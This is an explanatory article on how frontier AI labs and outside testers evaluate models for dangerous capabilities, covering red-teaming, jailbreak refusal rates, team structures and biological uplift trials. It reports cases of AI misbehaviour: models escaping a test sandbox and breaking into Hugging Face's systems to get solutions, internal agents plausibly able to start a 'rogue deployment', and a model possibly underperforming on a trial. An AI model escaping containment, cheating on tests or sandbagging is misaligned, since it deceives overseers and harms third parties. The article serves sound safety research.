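# How frontier AI labs test their models for dangerous capabilities, and what the results decide

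## What are red-teaming and dangerous-capability evaluations?

Red-teaming and dangerous-capability evaluations are two ways to find out whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could contribute to severe harm. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause such harm, or help a person do it, such as producing a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's computers. In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and look for harmful abilities or weak protections. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, do both before they release a new model and use the results to decide who may have access to it and under what restrictions.

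The two activities overlap, because a red team can carry out a dangerous-capability evaluation. But many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks that a lab can run on each new model to compare it with the last. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes one advantage of red teams, which is that they can tailor their attacks to the system they are testing. It also reports doubts about whether another team would find the same things. The results depend on who the testers are, what instructions they have and how many rounds of attack they get, and a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low.

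Labs often use red-teaming to work out what an evaluation should measure. In 2023 Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts who probed its model for harmful biological information, and as part of that work it developed quantitative tests of the model's abilities. The experts learned to jailbreak the model, or find inputs that get it to give help its safeguards should block. A model's safeguards are its training to refuse some requests, filters, limits on access, monitoring, and security for its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

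Much of the published testing comes from three labs: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and publishes the most detail; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Two organisations outside the labs test many of the same models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents to judge whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organisation with more than 100 technical staff that tests leading models before and after release. It moved to the Cabinet Office under that department's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

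### Capability, propensity and safeguards

People often confuse three questions about a model: what it can do (its capability), what it tends to do (its propensity), and whether the protections around it hold (its safeguards). A practice computer network, which security specialists call a cyber range, is a harmless place to distinguish them. Experts build AISI's ranges by arranging simulated machines, services and flaws into steps that an attacker must complete in order.

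To measure capability, testers put the model on the practice network, tell it to break in, and try to get its best possible performance. They call this effort elicitation, and it can include extra training, better instructions and added software tools. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the protections on a released model can hide how capable it is. If a model refuses to attack the network, testers don't learn whether it could. Labs therefore switch the filters off, or test a helpful-only model, a variant they train with little or no refusal behaviour.

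In December 2026 AISI published a test of this kind. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with stronger security controls than earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved the range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No model had completed even AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April. Once models pass a test every time, it can no longer measure improvement. Testers call this saturation, and they then have to build a harder test.

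Often what matters is uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with other available tools. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the large labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes the standard way to measure it. One group of people gets the model, a control group gets only something like web search, and the testers compare how many steps each group completes. On the practice network, beginners would attempt the same break-in, some with the model and some without it.

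A propensity test needs a different set-up, because telling the model to attack would spoil the result. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* defines these tests as ones that show which kinds of behaviour a model favours over others, where the kinds differ in something besides ability. A tester might ask the model to repair a fault on one machine, leave a second machine unlocked but off limits, and record whether the model enters it. Testers also find such evidence by accident. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts a case in which OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their sealed environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the test's solutions. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, but it also produced some of the plainest evidence yet of how models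 behave when they have a chance to cheat.

For a safeguard test, the lab puts the protections back. The tester, acting as an attacker, asks for help breaking into the network and, if the model refuses, tries to get round the refusal. OpenAI reported that its Astra model refused 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, and a fixed set of tests doesn't cover the new jailbreaks that an attacker might invent. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get past a model's safety training.

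The AISI and OpenAI figures show why the questions need separate answers. Astra was much better at hacking than the other model, and also much more likely to refuse. A reader who saw only the Zero Energy result would overestimate what an ordinary user could get from the public version, while the refusal rate alone doesn't indicate how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes capability tests as giving an upper bound on risk, but that bound will be too low if elicitation fails to draw out an ability. Propensity results can be skewed by evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves.

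### Why labs test before release

Anthropic (2024) has compared safety evaluations to the flight tests that a new aircraft must pass. Both take place before release, but a lab, unlike an aircraft engineer, does not design most of what its product can do. It trains a model largely by having it predict the next word across an enormous amount of text and then refines it with further training, and skills in chemistry or programming emerge along the way. Bengio and colleagues write that developers cannot always predict which behaviours will appear in a new model, or give the kind of quantified assurance that older safety-critical industries often require. Labs therefore have to test for dangerous abilities, some of which come with useful ones. A model that is good at finding flaws in software so that a company can fix them is, for the same reason, good at finding flaws to exploit.

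Testing has to happen early because release is hard to undo. When a lab publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and train away the refusals, and the lab cannot recall the copies. A lab that keeps the weights and sells access can withdraw the model, but not the answers people have already saved. Tests of closed models also give some warning of what open-weight models will soon be able to do. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the frontier in hacking ability, and its next comparison found a smaller gap. That later comparison does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the jumps that came with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

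Testing a model just before release comes late for some dangers. Thieves could steal its weights before then, and a lab's own staff use new models, often with wide access to the company's systems, before customers do. The Hugging Face break-in also happened before release, during testing.

### What labs test for, and why

Most large labs now have a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links levels of model ability to safeguards and decisions. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which it first issued in September 2023 and rewrote in February 2026. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. METR compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Fewer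 frameworks cover loss of control, and they use several names for it.

**Biological and chemical weapons.** Labs worry that a model could supply expertise that a would-be attacker lacks. The attacker might be a person with basic training who wants to make a known agent, or an expert who wants to make a new one. Anthropic calls the ability to help with known chemical and biological weapons CB-1, and the ability to help with novel ones CB-2. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices, even though the tests had not proved that they would.

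**Cyberattack.** Skilled hackers are scarce, but a user can run as many copies of a model as they can pay for. CSIS argues that AI can replace skilled attackers and make attacks more severe by finding and exploiting flaws faster than teams of human experts. It cites AISI's May 2026 report that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete alone was doubling every few months. AI companies have also caught criminals and state-linked groups using their models in real attacks.

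**Automation of AI research.** This capability is on the list because it could make every other danger arrive sooner, leaving less time to build protections, though it harms nobody directly. In the talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a Google DeepMind researcher gives another reason: if AI can replace a machine-learning researcher, a careless actor no longer needs to persuade skilled people to take part. Not every lab has accepted the argument. In METR's comparison, Meta's framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

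**Loss of control.** A model could itself cause harm by acting against the wishes of the people who run it. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* describes tests carried out by late 2023 by the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR grew, of whether Anthropic's models could gather resources, copy themselves and become hard to shut down. Anthropic later added tests of whether a model could mislead its users or undermine the systems that oversee it. The worry has since become less speculative. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which concluded that agents working inside those companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. Capability and propensity have to be tested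 together for this risk, because a model that could escape oversight but never tries to is a different problem from one that tries and fails. At the end of 2025, the labs' frameworks treated the risk differently. Google DeepMind's listed misalignment as a separate risk area, while OpenAI's tracked biological and chemical, cyber and AI self-improvement capabilities.

### From threat model to decision

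Testing starts with a threat model, a specific account of who could cause which harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. This determines which abilities are worth testing. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for hacking ability, considers AI agents that attack large corporate networks entirely on their own. Being able to write deceptive emails does not by itself make a model that kind of threat, but the risk rises dramatically if the model can also exploit flaws and move from machine to machine, even at a basic level. Testers then build tasks around the steps that matter, and the lab sets a capability threshold, a level of ability that requires stated safeguards or a halt (OpenAI names its thresholds High and Critical). Google DeepMind has aimed for its tests to give warning before a model reaches the dangerous level,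 leaving time to respond. If a model crosses the threshold, the lab adds safeguards, tests whether they hold, and decides whether to release the model, restrict it or keep it back. If the safeguards are not ready, the remaining option is a pause, which can mean halting training, internal use or release until stated conditions are met. In 2023, the UK government already listed readiness to pause development or deployment among the practices for frontier labs. The lab describes its tests and their results in a system card, a report published with the model, and Anthropic also issues a Risk Report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models.

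## Who does this work inside a lab, and what does the policy team contribute?

Policy staff at frontier labs have helped test models, in addition to the usual policy work of dealing with laws and lawmakers. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which runs many of the company's dangerous-capability evaluations, developed within its policy department, although its members are mostly technical researchers. This arrangement stems from a decision OpenAI made in 2019.

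### From GPT-2 to the first national-security tests

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a text for several paragraphs, but held back the full version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news or abuse. OpenAI released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Its policy staff, under Jack Clark, used the time between releases to look for misuse and arrange outside research. Irene Solaiman, Miles Brundage, Clark and colleagues described the process in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Researchers at Cornell University surveyed people on how credible they found the model's news stories, and terrorism specialists at the Middlebury Institute retrained it on extremist writing to see what propaganda it would produce. By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence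 of misuse. Some AI researchers had already dismissed the delay as a publicity stunt, and labs still face that charge when they warn about their own models.

With GPT-4, concern shifted towards the expert knowledge a model could provide. OpenAI began recruiting outside specialists in August 2022, seven months before the release. According to the GPT-4 system card, there were more than 50, from fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. Members of OpenAI's policy research staff, including Sandhini Agarwal and Lama Ahmad, helped run the exercise. The specialists questioned early versions of the model by hand, and OpenAI used their findings to train it to refuse harmful requests. One tester connected GPT-4 to chemistry search tools and had it find a purchasable substitute for a leukaemia drug. The same steps could have led to a dangerous compound.

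Clark had by then left to help found Anthropic, where the biosecurity project of 2023 went further. Anthropic described the project's leader that year as a member of technical staff and former UK government official. That description fits Logan Graham, a machine-learning researcher who advised the prime minister from 2020 to 2022 and then joined the company. Over six months, the specialists used a secure version of the model without the monitoring that covered public users. Anthropic reported that the model could sometimes give accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, though seldom in most areas. The company thought that serious risks might be two or three years away, and briefed governments and other labs on the details.

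Labs need both software engineers and people who know biosecurity officials to turn the experts' judgements into repeatable tests. This is partly why a policy department came to employ so many technical staff.

### Who does the testing now

The Frontier Red Team is small. It had 11 people in late 2024, according to a *Wall Street Journal* headline relayed by the newsletter Ben's Bites. Goldman (2025), in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models*, reported that it had about 15 people and sat in Clark's policy division, while Anthropic's other safety and security teams reported to its technical leaders. Graham (2025), in a biography for a US House hearing in December 2025, gave the same number of researchers and also mentioned dozens of outside contractors.

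SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) reports that on 11 March 2026 the company combined the red team with two other research teams in a new Anthropic Institute under Clark, who became head of public benefit. Sarah Heck took over a separate Public Policy team, whose subjects, Anthropic said, include model safety, export controls and energy prices. In August the company announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, would become its first chief global affairs officer. He is in charge of policy and government relations and reports to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. On paper, the red team is no longer in the same department as the staff who lobby. But Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*,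 a job advertisement for 2026, places the red team "within Anthropic's Policy organization". Anthropic either wrote the advertisement before the move or did not update it afterwards.

Other teams at Anthropic share the work. According to Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the red team and the Alignment Science team wrote threat models that year, and two other teams helped them build evaluations. A Responsible Scaling Team coordinated the work, while security and trust-and-safety staff worked on the protections. Anthropic now has a Safeguards team too, which its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes as a mix of policy, enforcement, data science and engineering staff. Anthropic advertised for a red-teamer on that team in *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026).

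OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in 2023 to study catastrophic risks, and the team has had three heads. TechCrunch's *OpenAI is looking for a new Head of Preparedness* reports that the company moved the first, Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning in less than a year. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over in July 2024 and left the following spring to work on healthcare. OpenAI was advertising for a successor in December 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post that month that the company needed a more nuanced understanding of how people could abuse its models' growing abilities (quoted in Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*).

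Scandinaro held the job for about five months. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice-president in July 2026, and that its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of the month. OpenAI denies this. It told The Next Web that it has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The newspaper and OpenAI agree that senior people in existing teams are now responsible for the separate subjects. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

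The Next Web gives arguments for and against the change. A single team can see all the risks together, and outsiders know whom to hold to account. But a central team can also file warnings and forget them, while specialists who sit with the engineers are closer to the models. In August, after the reorganisation, OpenAI slowed down a model because of its hacking ability, so it could still act under the new structure. The loss of experienced people is harder to dismiss. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Agarwal, who had gone on to lead safety teams, among those who left that summer, along with Heidecke, the head of ethics and the former head of mission alignment. In 2024, OpenAI had already dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for more powerful AI. Brundage, who co-wrote the GPT-2 report, had led that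 team.

Less is public about Google DeepMind, which does not appear to have published the size of the teams that do this work or a full account of who answers to whom. Goldman writes that the red teams there and at OpenAI sit closer to security and research than Anthropic's does. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes a group outside the model's development team that runs "assurance evaluations" to inform release decisions. The group shares its broad findings with the developers but withholds the test questions so that they can't train the model to pass. Governance specialists also take part in the research. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who has directed the lab's frontier safety and governance work, co-wrote its 2024 paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*.

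### What each group contributes

The work starts with choosing which harms to test for. In its 2023 project, Anthropic asked specialists what kind of information was dangerous, how an attacker would combine it, and how often and how accurately the model would have to supply it. Anthropic found that specialists reasonably disagreed about which risks to put first, even in the long-established fields of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so it consulted widely. It also found that putting numbers on threat models helped it set priorities. People with a background in government or security are useful because they know whom to ask and can judge which attackers are realistic. Engineers can say which steps of an attack a model might plausibly perform.

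A lab cannot write the whole test for nuclear weapons itself, because the facts needed to judge whether an answer is dangerous are classified. Anthropic therefore made an agreement with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) describes how government staff questioned Claude themselves in a classified environment. Anthropic shared the methods it had developed for other weapons, and the NNSA adapted them. By September 2025, Goldman reports, the tests had shown that the models could not give away sensitive nuclear information, and the two organisations had then built a tool that flags worrying conversations about nuclear technology. In a case like this, the policy team contributes the agreement, which has to settle who may see the model,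 who may see the answers and what the company may learn. Anthropic also has voluntary agreements under which the US and UK governments' AI institutes tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet before release.

Next, the lab commissions or builds the tests. By March 2025 Anthropic had worked with Carnegie Mellon University on practice networks of about 50 machines, and had used a virology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Someone has to find such partners, agree on what they may see, and check that the finished test still measures the harm the lab is worried about. Anthropic found that quick rounds of revision with specialists were the best way to catch tasks that were too easy, too hard or irrelevant. The engineers' role is clearer, because Anthropic lists their duties in an advertisement for a red team engineer. They build sealed test environments, software that runs evaluations at scale, and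 automated systems that assess models continuously. They also contribute to the reports that inform release decisions.

Then people have to decide what the scores mean under the framework. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet tests, novices with the model wrote better plans for obtaining a biological weapon than those without it, but even the best plan had mistakes that would have made it fail. Some specialists saw improvement in the model's knowledge, while others thought its errors too serious for an attack to succeed. Anthropic concluded that the model was below its threshold but getting closer. Besides the scores, that conclusion depended on how the company had worded the threshold, how much weight it gave to plans that would have failed, and how soon it expected the next model to do better. Governance staff try to limit argument by writing down beforehand which results would be unacceptable. Anthropic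 admits that this can produce crude or arbitrary thresholds, but says it also makes it harder to relax the standard when a release is due. Senior leaders, not the testers, approve the release.

Labs also have to tell the public what they find, and Anthropic explicitly gives that job to its red team. In August 2025 the team started its own blog and gave its first talk at DEF CON, a large hacking conference. Graham told Goldman that the team had spent time working out which information was too sensitive to share. A full account of a biological test could serve as instructions, so the published version has to leave out some evidence a sceptical reader would want.

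The last task is briefing officials. Graham lists frequent briefings to allied governments in his biography. Technical staff also brief officials. Anthropic told applicants in an older job advertisement that they might spend a day retraining a model, sketching a threat model with a national-security expert, or briefing a government. The job in the 2026 advertisement for cyber researchers includes experiments on what AI agents can do in a cyberattack and demonstrations that inform policymakers. Some of the policy work at Anthropic is therefore part of a researcher's job, while Heck's team argues for particular laws.

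### Reasons to find danger, and reasons not to

A team whose reports support its employer's case for regulation has a reason to make them alarming. Jen Weedon, who studies AI red-teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that placing the team under policy probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington and showed how talk of safety "doubles as strategy". Wendy Anderson, a former US defence official, said that companies known for safety help to shape the rules and win access to the most valuable government work. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has accused Anthropic's chief executive of using fear to get rules that would hurt rivals, which the chief executive called "an outrageous lie". The testers stayed in the debate after they were separated from the lobbyists in March 2026. In July, Graham called for safety standards across the industry, according to *Anthropic calls for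 industry-wide AI safety standards* (Revell, 2026).

Clark replies that the team exists to provide evidence for the company's decisions and for public debate, and that he put it under policy deliberately. He also expects the work to lead to a far larger market for AI, though he says safety is the main motive. The findings are a better reply, because the team has published results that were less alarming than they might have been, including the nuclear tests and the failed weapons plans. Its warnings about hacking have also held up. In August 2025 one of its researchers told the DEF CON audience that AI agents were already better at simulated attacks than many security professionals realised. Since then, AISI's tests have shown models taking over practice networks unaided, and OpenAI's models have broken into a real company. The suspicion of bias is harder to dispel for the claims about biological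 weapons, because much of the evidence is secret and outsiders can't easily check it.

The opposite suspicion is that testers have a financial reason to avoid delaying a model. In the older advertisement, Anthropic promised that equity would be "a major component" of a red team member's pay, on top of a salary of $250,000 to $450,000. The 2026 advertisement raised the top of the range to $850,000. A test result that delays a model could reduce the value of the tester's own shares. Anthropic offered to match staff donations of equity to charity three to one, on up to half of a grant, but a donor also has reason to want the shares to rise. Anthropic also expects the red team to be good for business. It has written that the team's work "helps us move faster, not slower", because planning tests and safeguards in advance lets the company advance with more confidence.

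A lab can gain both from persuading governments that AI in general is dangerous and from persuading customers that its own latest model is safe enough to use, and the same employee can sincerely believe both claims. General warnings are therefore weak evidence of a team's independence, weaker than a costly finding about the company's own product. The red team's assessments led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections, which it called a precaution. The protections cost money and blocked some users' questions, but the model still went on sale. Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told Goldman that the real test would be whether the company put its business second when its policy team raised a serious concern, and that nobody could know yet whether it would.

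Small failures can also show whether pressure is making a lab's testing stricter or looser. Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its RSP (Anthropic, 2023), and in October 2024 it listed ways it had fallen short in the policy's first year. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some evaluations had left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts, which would tend to make a model look less capable than it was. Anthropic judged the risk minimal. Its response included lengthening the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, but it judged the seriousness of its own lapses and then rewrote the rule itself.

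### Reporting a breach from inside

Labs have added some internal checks on their testers. By May 2024 Anthropic had an Alignment Stress Testing team whose job was to challenge the company's evaluations and conclusions. The team wrote a critique of whether the tests of Claude 3 Opus had drawn out the model's full ability, and the board received this critique with the test results. The company had also begun to let employees report breaches of the RSP anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy.

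Staff report through an outside company's website, which they can reach from a personal device or after leaving Anthropic. They get a password and can log in later to add documents or answer questions anonymously. In February 2026 Anthropic added more ways to report and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation, and it published the updated policy in March. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, points out that the policy covers only the RSP and leaves other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not published. It also found that outside research partners and evaluation organisations seem to be able to use the channel.

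Reports go by default to an executive whose own work may be the subject of the complaint, which is an obvious weakness. Anthropic has given some power to people further from management through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly.

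OpenAI's broader Raising Concerns Policy, published in 2024, covers legal and ethical violations as well as safety. A California law that took effect in January 2026 required large AI developers, including Google, to give staff who work on catastrophic risks a way to report dangers anonymously. But such channels are useful only if employees dare to use them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissal by OpenAI in October 2026 had left former colleagues afraid to speak.

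## How does a feared harm become a test? The case of biological weapons

To turn the fear of a biological attack into a test, specialists work out what an attacker would have to do, identify the steps where most people would fail, and find harmless tasks that need the same skills. They then measure how well a model does those tasks, or how much it helps people do them.

### From the fear to the tasks

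Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) first describes the attacker, who for known weapons (CB-1) is an individual or small group with limited resources. Anthropic prioritizes biological agents that could cause a pandemic. It reasons that an attacker would probably need many chemical attacks to do comparable damage, giving the authorities a chance to detect the early ones, while a pandemic might give no such warning. Terrorists have rarely used biological weapons, and never with mass casualties. But Covid-19 caused an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, so Anthropic considers even a modest rise in the likelihood of a deliberate pandemic important.

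Labs need a separate threat model for expert attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) distinguishes between lowering the barriers to entry for people with little expertise and increasing the maximum harm that sophisticated groups can do. This is roughly the distinction between CB-1 and CB-2.

Specialists then divide the attacker's path into stages, from the idea and the choice of agent through acquisition and production to release. At each stage they ask what an attacker would need, whether the attacker could get it without AI, and whether a model could supply it. A model can explain a method, find a mistake or do work on a computer, but it can't supply a laboratory. The stages that matter most for testing are the ones where people usually fail because they lack the kind of help a model can give.

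As an invented example, suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of getting through each of four stages and a 5% chance of getting through a fifth. The chance of completing all five is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05, or about 3%. If a model raises the chance at one of the easy stages to 100%, the overall chance is still below 4%. If it raises the chance at the hard stage from 5% to 20%, the overall chance rises to 13%. A high score on a test of an easy stage could therefore be a poor measure of the danger.

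Anthropic also expects that making a biological weapon would take months and that a non-expert would need dozens of answers from a model. It therefore prefers long, multi-step tests to single questions.

Labs can't ask testers to make a weapon, so they give them proxies, which are safer tasks that call for similar skills. A participant might write a plan that nobody will carry out, or practise laboratory techniques on a virus that doesn't cause disease. Anthropic says it is unsure how much its models would help a real attacker because the tests use proxies, nobody knows how skilled the attackers would be, and experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters.

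### Experts, exam questions and long tasks

The most flexible method is to let experts question the model. Anthropic (2026) described a large exercise of this kind in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public. More than a dozen specialists, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers, worked with the model on every stage of a hypothetical attack. They rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). Anthropic decided to treat a median of 2 (specific information that saves an expert time) as a meaningful sign of CB-1 ability. For CB-2, at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, would have to give a 4.

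The median rating was 2. Two biology experts gave a 3 and nobody gave a 4. Experts can follow up a suspicious answer and notice problems that no fixed test covers, but their ratings are opinions. Several experts found that the model helped most in subjects they knew least about, and one warned that this might be because people miss errors outside their own field.

Knowledge questions are cheaper and make models easy to compare. On SecureBio's virology test, which includes images, human experts average 22.1%, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% and Mythos Preview 57.4%. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes private biology and chemistry tests, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% in biology, and by 2025 the best models beat the experts by up to 60%. Low scores on such tests would be reassuring, because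 a model needs this knowledge to help an attacker. But high scores don't show that a novice could use the knowledge, and the leading models now all score high.

Long tasks come closer to real work. A model has to design a whole process, often with search and other software tools. Graders then mark the result against a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain. Anthropic uses two virology tasks of this kind and regards a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94, slightly above Claude Opus 4.6 on both, but the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0.89 on the first. The UK AI Security Institute marks protocols, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, out of ten, and any protocol scoring under five lacks at least one essential part. It also had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory to check the marks. Models began to write feasible protocols in late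 2024. In all these tasks the model works alone, so the scores don't show how much better a person would do with its help.

### Controlled uplift trials

An uplift trial measures that difference directly. Anthropic's best-known trial accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the design. Anthropic recruited groups of eight to ten people through two contracting firms and gave them up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

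The control group averaged 25%. The group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, plus or minus 13 points, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 2.53 times. Every participant in that group still made critical errors. The group with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, averaged 42%, an uplift of 1.70 times. Anthropic's threshold for stricter protections was 2.8 times.

Few other companies had done anything similar at the time. The Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed no human uplift trial for the other six, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI had, however, run a trial of GPT-4 in January 2024 with 50 biologists and 50 students. The gains were small enough that chance could explain them.

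An invented example shows how uncertain these ratios can be. Suppose a control group averages 25% and an assisted group 60%. The uplift ratio is 60 ÷ 25 = 2.4, below a threshold of 2.8. But if each group has nine people, a different nine would have produced a somewhat different average. Suppose the standard deviation, which measures how far individual scores spread around the average, is 15 points in both groups. The standard error, the typical distance between a group's average and the true average, is then 15 ÷ √9 = 5 points.

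The standard error of five points is a twelfth of 60 but a fifth of the control group's 25, so most of the uncertainty comes from the control group. Squaring each fraction, adding the squares and taking the root gives the standard error of the ratio's logarithm, √((5/60)² + (5/25)²) ≈ 0.22. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is therefore about 1.6 to 3.7, so the lab can't tell whether the model is far below the threshold of 2.8 or well above it. With 144 people in each group, sixteen times as many, the standard errors would shrink by three quarters to 1.25 points, and the interval would narrow to about 2.2 to 2.7, all of it below the threshold.

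In a group of nine, one person can also change the verdict. If one member of the control group had scored 36 points lower, the control average would have been 21% and the ratio 2.9. The difficulty of the task matters too. If it were easy enough for the control group to average 36%, the ratio would be below 2.8 even if the other group's plans were perfect.

The Opus 4 result has the same problem. Its 63% score had a margin of 13 points either way, giving a range of 50% to 76%. That is 2.0 to 3.0 times the control average, even if the control group's 25% is treated as exact, so the trial could not show whether the model was above or below 2.8 times. Anthropic applied the stricter protections anyway, because it was no longer comfortable ruling out that the model needed them, and kept Sonnet 4 under the basic ones. It has since reserved this expensive trial for models below the frontier and compares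 stronger models with Opus 4 on automated tests. In February 2026 it was still citing the Opus 4 trial as evidence about Opus 4.6.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran a harder trial with better-qualified people. Biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The virus was difficult, but scientists had already published the method. Graders scored each protocol on a 96-point rubric that listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Six people had only the internet, ten had Opus 4.6 and twelve had a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview.

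The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group, and wrote significantly better protocols than the people who had only the internet. Anthropic had said it would consider an average below 1.8 notable. The best protocol had two failures, and all but two participants had at least four. Working alone in five further attempts, the model averaged 4.0, so the biologists added little to what it could do without them.

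Oddly, people using Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than people using its successor, Opus 4.6. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a July 2026 comparison of labs' tests, calls the evidence on biological uplift ambiguous and uneven across stages, and suggests that Opus 4.6 may have recognised the trial and underperformed. The difference could also have arisen because the groups were small or because the Opus 4.5 participants could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

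Trials with novices have found larger effects on written tasks. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing a feasible protocol for viral recovery, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* says this made success almost five times more likely, which confuses odds with probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 1 to 4, and multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of 54%, which is 2.7 times as high.

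*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten novices had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had technical training and mostly did one task each, either with models or without. Novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without, with a confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not using the models as well as they could.

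A model's uplift also depends on what it is compared with. Anthropic compares its models with the tools available in 2023, before models were much help. The AI developer Reflection compared its new model, Beam, with a rival's model, Kimi K3, to learn how much risk releasing Beam would add. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used one of the two models to plan the reconstruction of a virus, and graders checked the plans for 14 elements that a workable protocol would need. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Even clear evidence of no difference would not have shown that Beam was safe, since both models might help a great deal.

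### Novices in a laboratory

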